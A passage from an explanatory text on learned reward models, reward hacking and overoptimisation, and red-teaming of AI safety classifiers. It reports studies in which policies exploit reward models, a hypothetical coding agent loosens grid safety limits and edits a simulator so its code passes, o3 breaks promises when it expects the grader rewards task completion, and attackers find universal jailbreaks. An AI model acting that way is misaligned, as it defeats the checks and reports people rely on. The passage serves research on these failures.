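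Some reward models for robots have learned the easier pattern. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) tested three leading reward models on videos of robots failing at their tasks. All three kept raising the reward as the videos went on, even while the robot was failing. In their training data, visible progress usually went with success, much as length goes with facts in the toy example. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on simple tasks such as picking up and placing an object, but were close to chance on more complicated ones. The paper recommends training on explicit examples of failure, which would separate progress from success.

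### Testing with reworded inputs

Developers can rule out some candidate functions without collecting new judgments. If someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning, a function that measures quality should give it about the same score, whatever the right score is.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 kinds of change to questions and answers from RewardBench, such as paraphrasing text, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation marks and wrapping everything in quotation marks. In one of the more hostile tests, they added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct code and "good" to every line of the incorrect code. All ten leading reward models they tested, three of them generative, lost accuracy, and some did worse than chance after certain changes. Among the seven non-generative models, the one most accurate on the original questions lost first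 place under 18 of the 28 changes.

The mathematics questions accidentally reproduced the toy example. Every correct solution put its final answer in a box, while every incorrect one put it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could have scored 100% just by preferring the boxed answer. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A model that relied only on the box would have scored zero, so even the worst affected models were probably responding partly to the mathematics.

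Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to ignore paraphrasing. For each answer y with a human rating s, they made a paraphrase y′ and minimised

(r(y) − s)² + α · (r(y) − r(y′))²

The first term of the loss penalises a wrong score, and the second, weighted by α = 10, penalises different scores for two versions with the same meaning. If the rating is 3 and the model scores the two versions 3.2 and 2.8, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 1.6, so most of the loss comes from the inconsistency.

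On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the accuracy of a reward model trained in the usual way fell from 70.6% to 54.1% when the researchers changed the inputs. The consistent model started lower, at 66.4%, but fell only to 57.7%. It also resisted changes very different from paraphrasing, although it had trained only on paraphrases. On altered safety questions, however, it scored 73.1%, compared with 75.3% for the usual model. Using it for best-of-64 selection and for further training led to better answers, which won up to 59% of comparisons judged by a language model.

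Invariance tests supply a small part of a semantics. If a reward model ranks A above B, but ranks B above A after someone rewords both without changing their meaning, at least one of the rankings is wrong. We can know this without asking a rater or deciding which ranking is wrong. The rule that a change of wording alone should not change the ranking is a criterion of error independent of the network, just as the rules of temporal logic are independent of the system being checked.

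People cannot identify the right function by invariance alone. A network that gave every answer the same score would pass every invariance test, and L would pass any test that kept the number of words the same. People also have to decide what counts as the same meaning. Wu and colleagues note that adding ten quotation marks to each side of an answer preserves its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so they mainly compare rankings instead of raw scores.

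### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers can test every possible answer when the answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

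Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One, built on Gemma, put "love" first and also rated "wonder" and "hope" highly. The other, built on Llama, put "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" a little further down. The Gemma model ranked mostly slurs and words for violence lowest, while the Llama model ranked mostly fragments of computer code lowest. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because those words often appear in rejected answers in the training data.

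Among the ten reward models, those with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard ranked tokens more alike, and sharing a base model had a much smaller additional effect. Most models also gave higher scores to more common words. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, some replies that had scored well for the best thing scored well again, including "depends" and "impossible", so the two sets of scores were not simply the reverse of each other.

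This is the closest anyone has come to writing out a reward model's full function, but it covers only a tiny part of that function. With Gemma's vocabulary, the same question has about 65 billion possible answers of just two tokens. Raters have probably never judged most of the one-token answers, and a well-trained policy would rarely reply with a piece of code, so the differences at the bottom of the rankings may not matter much in practice.

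A complete list of scores also doesn't show which scores are correct. The training data may not contain a comparison that settles whether "freedom" should score higher than "love", and different raters would answer differently. If so, neither ranking is a mistake, and the developers unknowingly chose one of them when they chose a base model.

### Looking inside reward models

Researchers can also look inside the network for evidence about the function. In probing, they leave the network unchanged and train a small classifier on its internal representation of an answer, to see whether the representation contains particular information. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

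On the easier version of the test, probes on the best eight-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.6% accuracy. Probes on the language model it was built from averaged 75.2%, so most of this information was there before preference training. The averages may also overstate how much the networks encode. Five quite different reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which could happen if their probes always predicted the more common label.

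A successful probe shows that a network represents a quality, but the network's score may not depend on that quality. A reward model could represent correctness clearly and still reward length. Huo and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the probes are relevant. They trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train the same policy. For every quality, reward models with more accurate probes produced better policies, with a correlation above 0.8. Extra data probably improved both the probes and the policies, so the correlation does not prove that the policies improved because of what the probes detected.

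The same researchers also used these representations to filter answers during reinforcement learning. They located typical examples of each quality in the reward model's internal space and discarded any answer that was far from all of them. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with its starting point, against 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. The filter reduces how often training relies on the reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers, but it does not determine what those scores should be.

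More detailed methods try to explain where a score comes from. In most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final representation, which is itself a sum of contributions from every layer. Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026) uses this to divide a score exactly among the network's components. It then compares these shares with a causal test, which replaces a component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and measures how much the score changes.

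The two methods ranked the components differently. In one comparison of helpfulness, a component in the last layer had the largest share of the score, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing activity in the first layer had the largest effect, although that layer's share of the score was unremarkable. Across 64 components, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The test used only three pairs of answers for each model, so the exact figures are unreliable. Changing the first layer also disrupts every later layer, so the large effect there does not show that the first layer computes helpfulness.

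Nadaf also looked for directions in the representation that correspond to concepts. In one reward model, moving the representation towards "confidence" or towards "hedging" raised the score by almost the same amount. Since confidence and hedging are near opposites, the two directions may share something more general that raises the score, and their names may be misleading.

Sparse autoencoders come closer to giving the parts of a score a meaning. These additional networks rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a large set, and researchers then try to name the features. *IR³* (2026) uses them to express a reconstructed reward function as roughly a sum of each feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, a feature for citing sources with a weight of 0.5 and an activity of 2 would add one point to the score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models*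 (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to detect and reduce unstable preferences.

Such a scorecard looks like a rubric, but researchers have to discover what its criteria mean, and they can get them wrong. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70.7% of the reliably interpretable features it studied in language models generally had one meaning when judged by the text that activates them and another when judged by their effect on the output. In a reward model, the weight gives a feature's direct effect on the score, but the feature's name usually still comes from the text that activates it. A feature called "cites sources" might respond to brackets and dates instead.

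Even a complete description of what a reward model rewards would not be a semantics, which has to specify what would make the model's scores right or wrong. Interpretability is more useful for finding candidate functions that nobody had thought of. If a company discovered that its reward model's score depended on word count, it would know to ask raters to compare a concise answer containing four facts with a padded one containing two.

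## What happens when a system is optimised against the learned specification

A reward model that overrates long answers does little damage until someone optimises a policy against it. Suppose 1% of the base policy's answers are padded, and the reward model scores padded answers 5 and concise ones 2, like the length-counting function in the earlier example. Only about 2% of pairs drawn from the base policy contain one answer of each kind, so ranking all of those pairs wrongly lowers the reward model's held-out accuracy by about 2 points. If a developer then trains the policy with the usual KL penalty, weighted by β, the optimal policy pads 17% of its answers when β is 1 and 80% when β is 0.5.

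Training a system against a network's scores shifts the answers it produces towards the network's mistakes, even without an attacker, because answers that the network overrates become more common and answers that it underrates become rarer. Most distribution shifts have outside causes, such as a company starting to serve a new country, but the training itself causes this one. The argument for learning a specification assumes that measured agreement extends to the cases that arise in use, and here the network's own scores help determine those cases.

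### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make a policy worse. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and nothing that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

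Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. This pair of true and proxy rewards is unhackable, because whenever one set of clean rooms earns more proxy reward than another, it is worth at least as much to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic then earns more than cleaning only the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 2).

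A proxy that ignores differences between rooms can also be hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns a reward of 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it assigns more reward to the attic and bedroom together than to the kitchen alone, while the owner would prefer the kitchen.

The analysis so far assumes that the robot always cleans the same rooms. If it can also choose at random, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom gives an average score of 0.5 for cleaning the attic half the time and 0 for always cleaning the kitchen. The owner values these policies at 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order and is hackable, although it looked safe before.

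Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. The same result holds when only policies that nearly maximise the proxy are considered. For any finite set of policies, however, there is a proxy that is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

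The definition is very strict. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.5 for the kitchen. A robot that maximises this proxy cleans the whole house, but the proxy and the true reward still count as a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, scores higher on the proxy than always cleaning only the kitchen and is worth less to the owner.

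Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find if they are complicated. For example, it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward undervalues solving climate change, because a robot won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues also note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

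Even so, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using reward learning to produce a policy in a controlled setting and validating that policy before deployment. The theorem rules out justifying a learned reward with a promise that it is safe to optimise by any amount and in any way, but it does not rule out weaker promises about limited optimisation.

### How the true reward rises and falls

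To find out how much optimisation is too much, researchers need to know the true reward at every stage, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

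The proxy reward kept rising as optimisation continued, but the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-N selection: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The values of a and b depend on the reward model, and the gold reward declines earlier when b is larger. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The KL divergence of best-of-N selection is log N − (N − 1)/N, so if the gold reward peaked at N = 32, the gain would disappear by about N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

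Part of the gap between proxy and gold rewards comes from selecting on noise. If a score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any increase in the score comes from error. The score then overstates the true reward, but the true reward still rises. It falls only if the relationship between the two changes as the policy produces outputs unlike the training data. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths greater than any in it. Gao and colleagues think such failures outside the training distribution explain most of the decline.

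Larger proxy models and more comparisons made the decline less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for both.

The experiment leaves out two dangers. People's labels can differ from what they want, but the gold model was correct by definition. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

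Direct preference optimisation and related methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In these methods, β · log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) acts as an implicit reward for the answer. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the base policy. When the penalty was weak, the best policies often appeared after only a quarter of the training data. After controlling for model size, how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences had almost no relation to the quality of the policy.

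### From held-out agreement to a guarantee

A guarantee weaker than unhackability needs a measure of how good a proxy is before optimisation and a limit on how far the policy moves. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) provides both. Its measure is the correlation, ρ, between the proxy and true rewards over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere. The paper defines reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimised for a positively correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

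In one of their examples, a policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true reward is for short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But a policy that maximises average speed parks its cars on the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway flows freely and everyone else waits indefinitely.

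Their definition connects optimisation to held-out testing. If a learned reward generalizes well to new cases from the base policy, it should correlate well with the true reward on those cases. Laidlaw and colleagues then prove that, for any policy that does nothing the base policy would never do,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average ratio of a behaviour's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, minus one, with the average taken over the new policy's behaviour. Given a value for ρ, a developer can calculate the right-hand side without observing the true reward. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has gone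 up.

Best-of-N selection on a single prompt shows how the guarantee behaves. Suppose the proxy scores of the base policy's answers are normally distributed. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer by N · u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of the others it outscores. The square of this factor averages N²/(2N − 1) over the base policy's answers, so χ² is N²/(2N − 1) − 1.

| N | Gain in proxy reward | χ² | Guaranteed true gain, ρ = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, ρ = 0.6 |
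|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.66 | none |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.25 | none | none |

For N = 16 and ρ = 0.9, the penalty is √(0.19 × 7.26), or 1.17, so the guarantee is (1.77 − 1.17)/0.9 = 0.66. The guarantee is highest, at 0.71, when N is about 9 or 10. After that, the penalty grows faster than the proxy reward.

A policy can still do well after its guarantee has lapsed. If the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal, the true gain in standard deviations is the proxy gain times their correlation ρ. With ρ = 0.9, the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 64 would have a true reward 2.1 standard deviations above average, even though the theorem guarantees nothing.

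Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst case for a given policy, which is the true reward that makes it score lowest while keeping the same correlation with the proxy. For N = 64 and ρ = 0.9, their formula gives a true reward that rises with the proxy score until roughly the top 5% of answers, then drops so steeply that the top 1% are worse than average. Best-of-64 mostly picks from the top few percent. Their method also gives a tighter guarantee, 0.72 instead of 0.59 at N = 4, but both guarantees end at exactly the same point. A developer who knows only the correlation cannot tell the harmless case from the damaging one.

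Agreement rates give a rough idea of how high the correlation is likely to be. In the jointly normal case, the proxy and true rewards agree on 86% of pairs if their correlation is 0.9, and on 70% if it is 0.6. The reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments agreed with human labels about 70% of the time. Their correlation with raters' average judgment was probably higher than 0.6, since individual labels are noisy. But the theorem depends on the correlation with the true reward, and estimates from held-out labels will be too high if the raters share a bias.

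Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach in five environments: the traffic simulator, a pandemic in which the policy sets lockdown rules, insulin dosing for simulated diabetes patients, a chatbot, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. For the chatbot, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better.

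| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

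Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty always made the policy worse than the base policy. With the χ² penalty, the policy improved on the base policy in all five environments. That result is for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, and a developer who cannot observe the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. The researchers did not train a chatbot on its "true" reward, which was a larger reward model, because they found that enough optimisation led to hacking of that model too.

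### How much optimisation the data can support

Laidlaw and colleagues take the quality of the proxy as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can buy. In their model, the gain in true reward over the base policy is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, K is the most KL divergence the policy may use, and M is the number of comparisons. The remaining number, p, is the chance that any given answer is a possible answer to the current prompt.

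The gain has two limits, and the smaller one applies. A policy that stays within K of the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the true reward. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and they provide no information about any other answers. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average, so each additional answer helps less.

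If p is 0.01, the data limit is about 4.2σ with 300,000 comparisons and 4.7σ with 3 million, so ten times as much labelling raises the limit by about 12%. Reaching these limits takes a KL divergence of at least 8.7 and 11.0 respectively. Moving further from the base policy cannot raise the limit, but exposes the policy to more of the proxy's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing K in line with log(pM).

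The model makes strong assumptions. Each answer's reward is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, so learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about a similar answer. The developer also chooses which pairs to compare without knowing anything about their rewards. A reward model is useful because it generalizes from answers people judged to ones they didn't, but in this model only p captures that generalization, and p reflects how often different prompts share possible answers. A network that had learned what makes an explanation clear could do better than the formula allows.

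The formula nevertheless describes their experiments well. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true reward. With the smallest proxies and noiseless labels, a curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

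A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxies. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger proxies. The results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The true rewards in the experiment were not quite normally distributed, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on that assumption. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the pattern with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning, since they only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had written.

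Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy are more pessimistic in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They consider a very capable agent that maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The developer could fix either loophole after noticing it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

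Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what an agent with no knowledge of the world would achieve. They prove a lower bound on how much information a reward must contain about the developer's wishes to avoid this:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × (bits from the safety threshold)

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest single outcome if it tried. A reward that identifies only one safe outcome is useless if the agent cannot reach it, so the reward has to identify a great many alternatives as well. Suppose true reward has to average at least 0.5, optimising an arbitrary goal would give about 0.001, and no single outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The last factor is then about 4 bits, and the reward needs about 4 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one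 bit, so specifying the reward through comparisons alone would take at least 4 billion of them.

This theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues extend it to clusters of similar outcomes with the same reward, and argue that the number of bits would still be enormous. They assume that all the outcomes in a cluster are equally attainable, which seems doubtful for broad clusters. A capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in which the grid runs safely, even if it couldn't reach a particular one, and the multiplier would then be close to one instead of a billion. So the theorem shows how dangerous maximisation would be if a learned reward generalized poorly, but not that it must generalize poorly.

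### Staying near the base policy

The same paper contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. As long as uninformed policies are not all equally good, some reward and some limited amount of optimisation will do better than an uninformed policy, however little information the developer can supply. Developers already limit optimisation by penalising KL divergence, stopping training early, or keeping N small in best-of-N selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a cap on N also caps the KL divergence, but that this limit no longer holds if developers let N grow.

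The usual KL penalty may protect less than it appears to. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but gold reward at a given distance was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could depend on their training settings.

KL divergence also stays fairly small when a rare answer becomes common. Suppose the base policy gives some absurd answer once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises this to one in ten. The KL divergence is only 0.60, slightly less than for choosing the best of four answers. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, roughly the same as for choosing the best of 200. A chi-squared penalty would therefore discourage the absurd answer much more strongly.

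According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), χ² is the natural choice of distance when one measures a reward model's quality by its average squared error, but other distances would suit other measures of quality. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, χ² did better in most environments, but the difference for the chatbot was small, 16.94 against 16.81.

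What the penalty compares can matter more than its formula. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but over thousands of steps the small reductions add up and the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. Penalising differences in actions therefore failed there, while penalising differences in the situations the policy reached worked. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because a series of ordinary-looking steps can lead to a situation that nobody tested.

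Staying close to the base policy also limits improvement. In the pandemic simulator, the χ² penalty raised the true reward from −12.26 to −11.17, but a policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65. Most of the possible improvement lay in behaviour that the base policy rarely showed. A guarantee of doing no worse than the base policy is also little use if the base policy is bad.

### New labels for new behaviour

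Instead of holding the policy back, developers can collect judgments of what it has started to do. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound that shows why this helps. The shortfall from optimising a learned reward instead of the true one is at most half the product of three quantities:

- the strength of optimisation, which is 1/β in the penalised training problem
- the largest factor by which the optimised policies make any answer more common than it is among the labelled answers
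- the variance of the learned reward's error on the labelled answers

In the padded-answer example, training raised the share of padded answers from 1% to 80%. If the company had labels only for the base policy's answers, the factor for padded answers would be 80. If it labelled enough additional padded answers to bring their share of the labelled set to 40%, the factor would be 2. The average error would probably rise at first, because the network misjudges the newly labelled answers, but the company could then use those labels to correct the network.

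Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of doing this repeatedly. Their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold reward of b · d · log k if developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each. Four rounds would add about 1.4 times b · d. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it cannot hold for arbitrarily short rounds. New labels also don't reduce the part of the gap that comes from selecting on noise.

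People can also use new labels to repair a hand-written reward. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) first trains a policy on the written reward. Raters compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and a network learns a correction to add to the written reward. The process then repeats. Training discourages any correction where the written reward already agrees with the raters. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising it for the preferred one. For example, if raters objected to cars blocking an on-ramp, the correction would mainly penalise blocking and leave the reward for ordinary driving unchanged.

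In the four environments other than the chatbot, this method matched or beat every alternative that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, including learning a reward from scratch. It usually needed far fewer comparisons, and it still worked when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. However, the labels were simulated from the true reward, so they contained no systematic rater mistakes.

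The researchers also trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repairs. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but eventually got worse in the insulin simulator. The raters had compared only behaviour that appeared during the repairs, and further training produced behaviour they had not seen. A company that repairs a reward this way would have to check the policy's behaviour for as long as training continues, or stop training when it stops collecting labels.

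Fresh labels work less well if the policy has learned to infer what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took a late training version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and taught it different beliefs about what its grader rewarded. It broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task, compared with 9% when taught that the grader rewarded honesty. Such a policy could score well on each new round of labels by learning what the raters check, and behave differently wherever it expects nobody to check.

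## What red-teaming shows

Suppose a company picks 3,000 conversations at random from its traffic, and experts find that its safety classifier handled all of them correctly. If the classifier fails on a fraction p of such conversations, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)^3,000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate in its traffic is below about 0.1%. In general, if a test of n cases finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. The test cases must be independent and come from the same source as the cases in use, as they must for the intervals around held-out accuracy.

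If only one wording in a billion gets past the classifier, a test of ordinary traffic will almost never include it, but an attacker may go looking for it. Red-teamers therefore search for failures. Training a policy against a reward model is a similar search, for answers that the reward model scores too highly.

If red-teamers make 3,000 attempts to find a flaw and all of them fail, the result puts no upper limit on any failure rate. The attempts are not a random sample, because each one depends on what the red-teamers know and how earlier attempts went. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its classifier has a serious flaw. If the team would find such a flaw 90% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to 9%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still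 44%.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this idea. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2026) holds that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would probably not have agreed so well had it been false. The term "severe test" comes from Karl Popper, who asked scientists to try sincerely to overthrow their theories. Mayo replies that sincerity is not enough. For example, a red team could work hard for months and still have almost no chance of finding a flaw because all its members know the same few techniques.

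Mayo's earlier essay, *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), uses the pressure tests on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig as an example. Readings in the safe range were poor evidence of safety if the workers kept lowering the pressure until the well passed. If a dangerous well would pass such a test 80% of the time, a pass supports the claim that the well is safe with a severity of only 0.2.

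Mayo would accept the 90% and the 20% in the red-teaming example, but not the 9% and the 44%, because severity measures how well people have tested a claim and she doesn't turn it into a probability that the claim is true. Her Bayesian opponents want that probability, but to calculate it they need to know how often the search would miss the flaw if it existed. Both sides therefore need the team's chance of finding a flaw, which is the hardest number to get.

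Mayo also warns against testing a claim only against a weak rival. Seeing one white swan strongly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly tests the first claim, because the sighting would be unsurprising even if only 60% of swans were white. Similarly, a classifier that resists every published attack is clearly better than one that fails against them, but a classifier with an undiscovered weakness would also resist those attacks.

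One way to estimate the power of a search for flaws is to run it on several systems and see whether it finds any. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports such a test by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. The researchers collected more than 60 published techniques and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models.

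The random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were half as many expert-guided attacks, but they produced 385 and 231, respectively. Neither method produced any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both methods worked on some models, their failure on these two is better evidence of the models' resistance than if the methods had worked on none.

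The random attacks are also a true sample. If they were independent, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations are universal jailbreaks for either of the two models that resisted them. But this limit applies only to combinations of published techniques, which the developers of those models had probably prepared for. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum and does not regard a model that meets it as secure.

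### How Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues relied largely on red-teaming to argue that their classifiers were adequate. They started with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and what to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They then trained one classifier to screen questions and another to screen answers.

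Anyone can read the constitution and object to a category, as with a rubric, but reading it does not show whether the networks learned those categories. To test this, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The attackers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for one method that got the guarded model to answer all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of an unguarded model's answer.

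Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the attackers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because they calibrated it against participants' self-reported hours. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and no attacker answered more than six even by combining several methods.

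The contest was a more severe test in some ways, because the attackers knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had passed, which a real attacker would find hard to judge. It was less severe in that answers with half the detail already earned payment, so people had little reason to look for anything stronger. The choice of questions also affected the results, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest.

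The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a system that refuses that much is easier to defend. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, and it blocked over 95% of a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the contest's attackers never faced this version, so the evidence of resistance to human attackers and the evidence of practicality came from different networks.

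In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Then four participants did, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal.

### The 2026 successor

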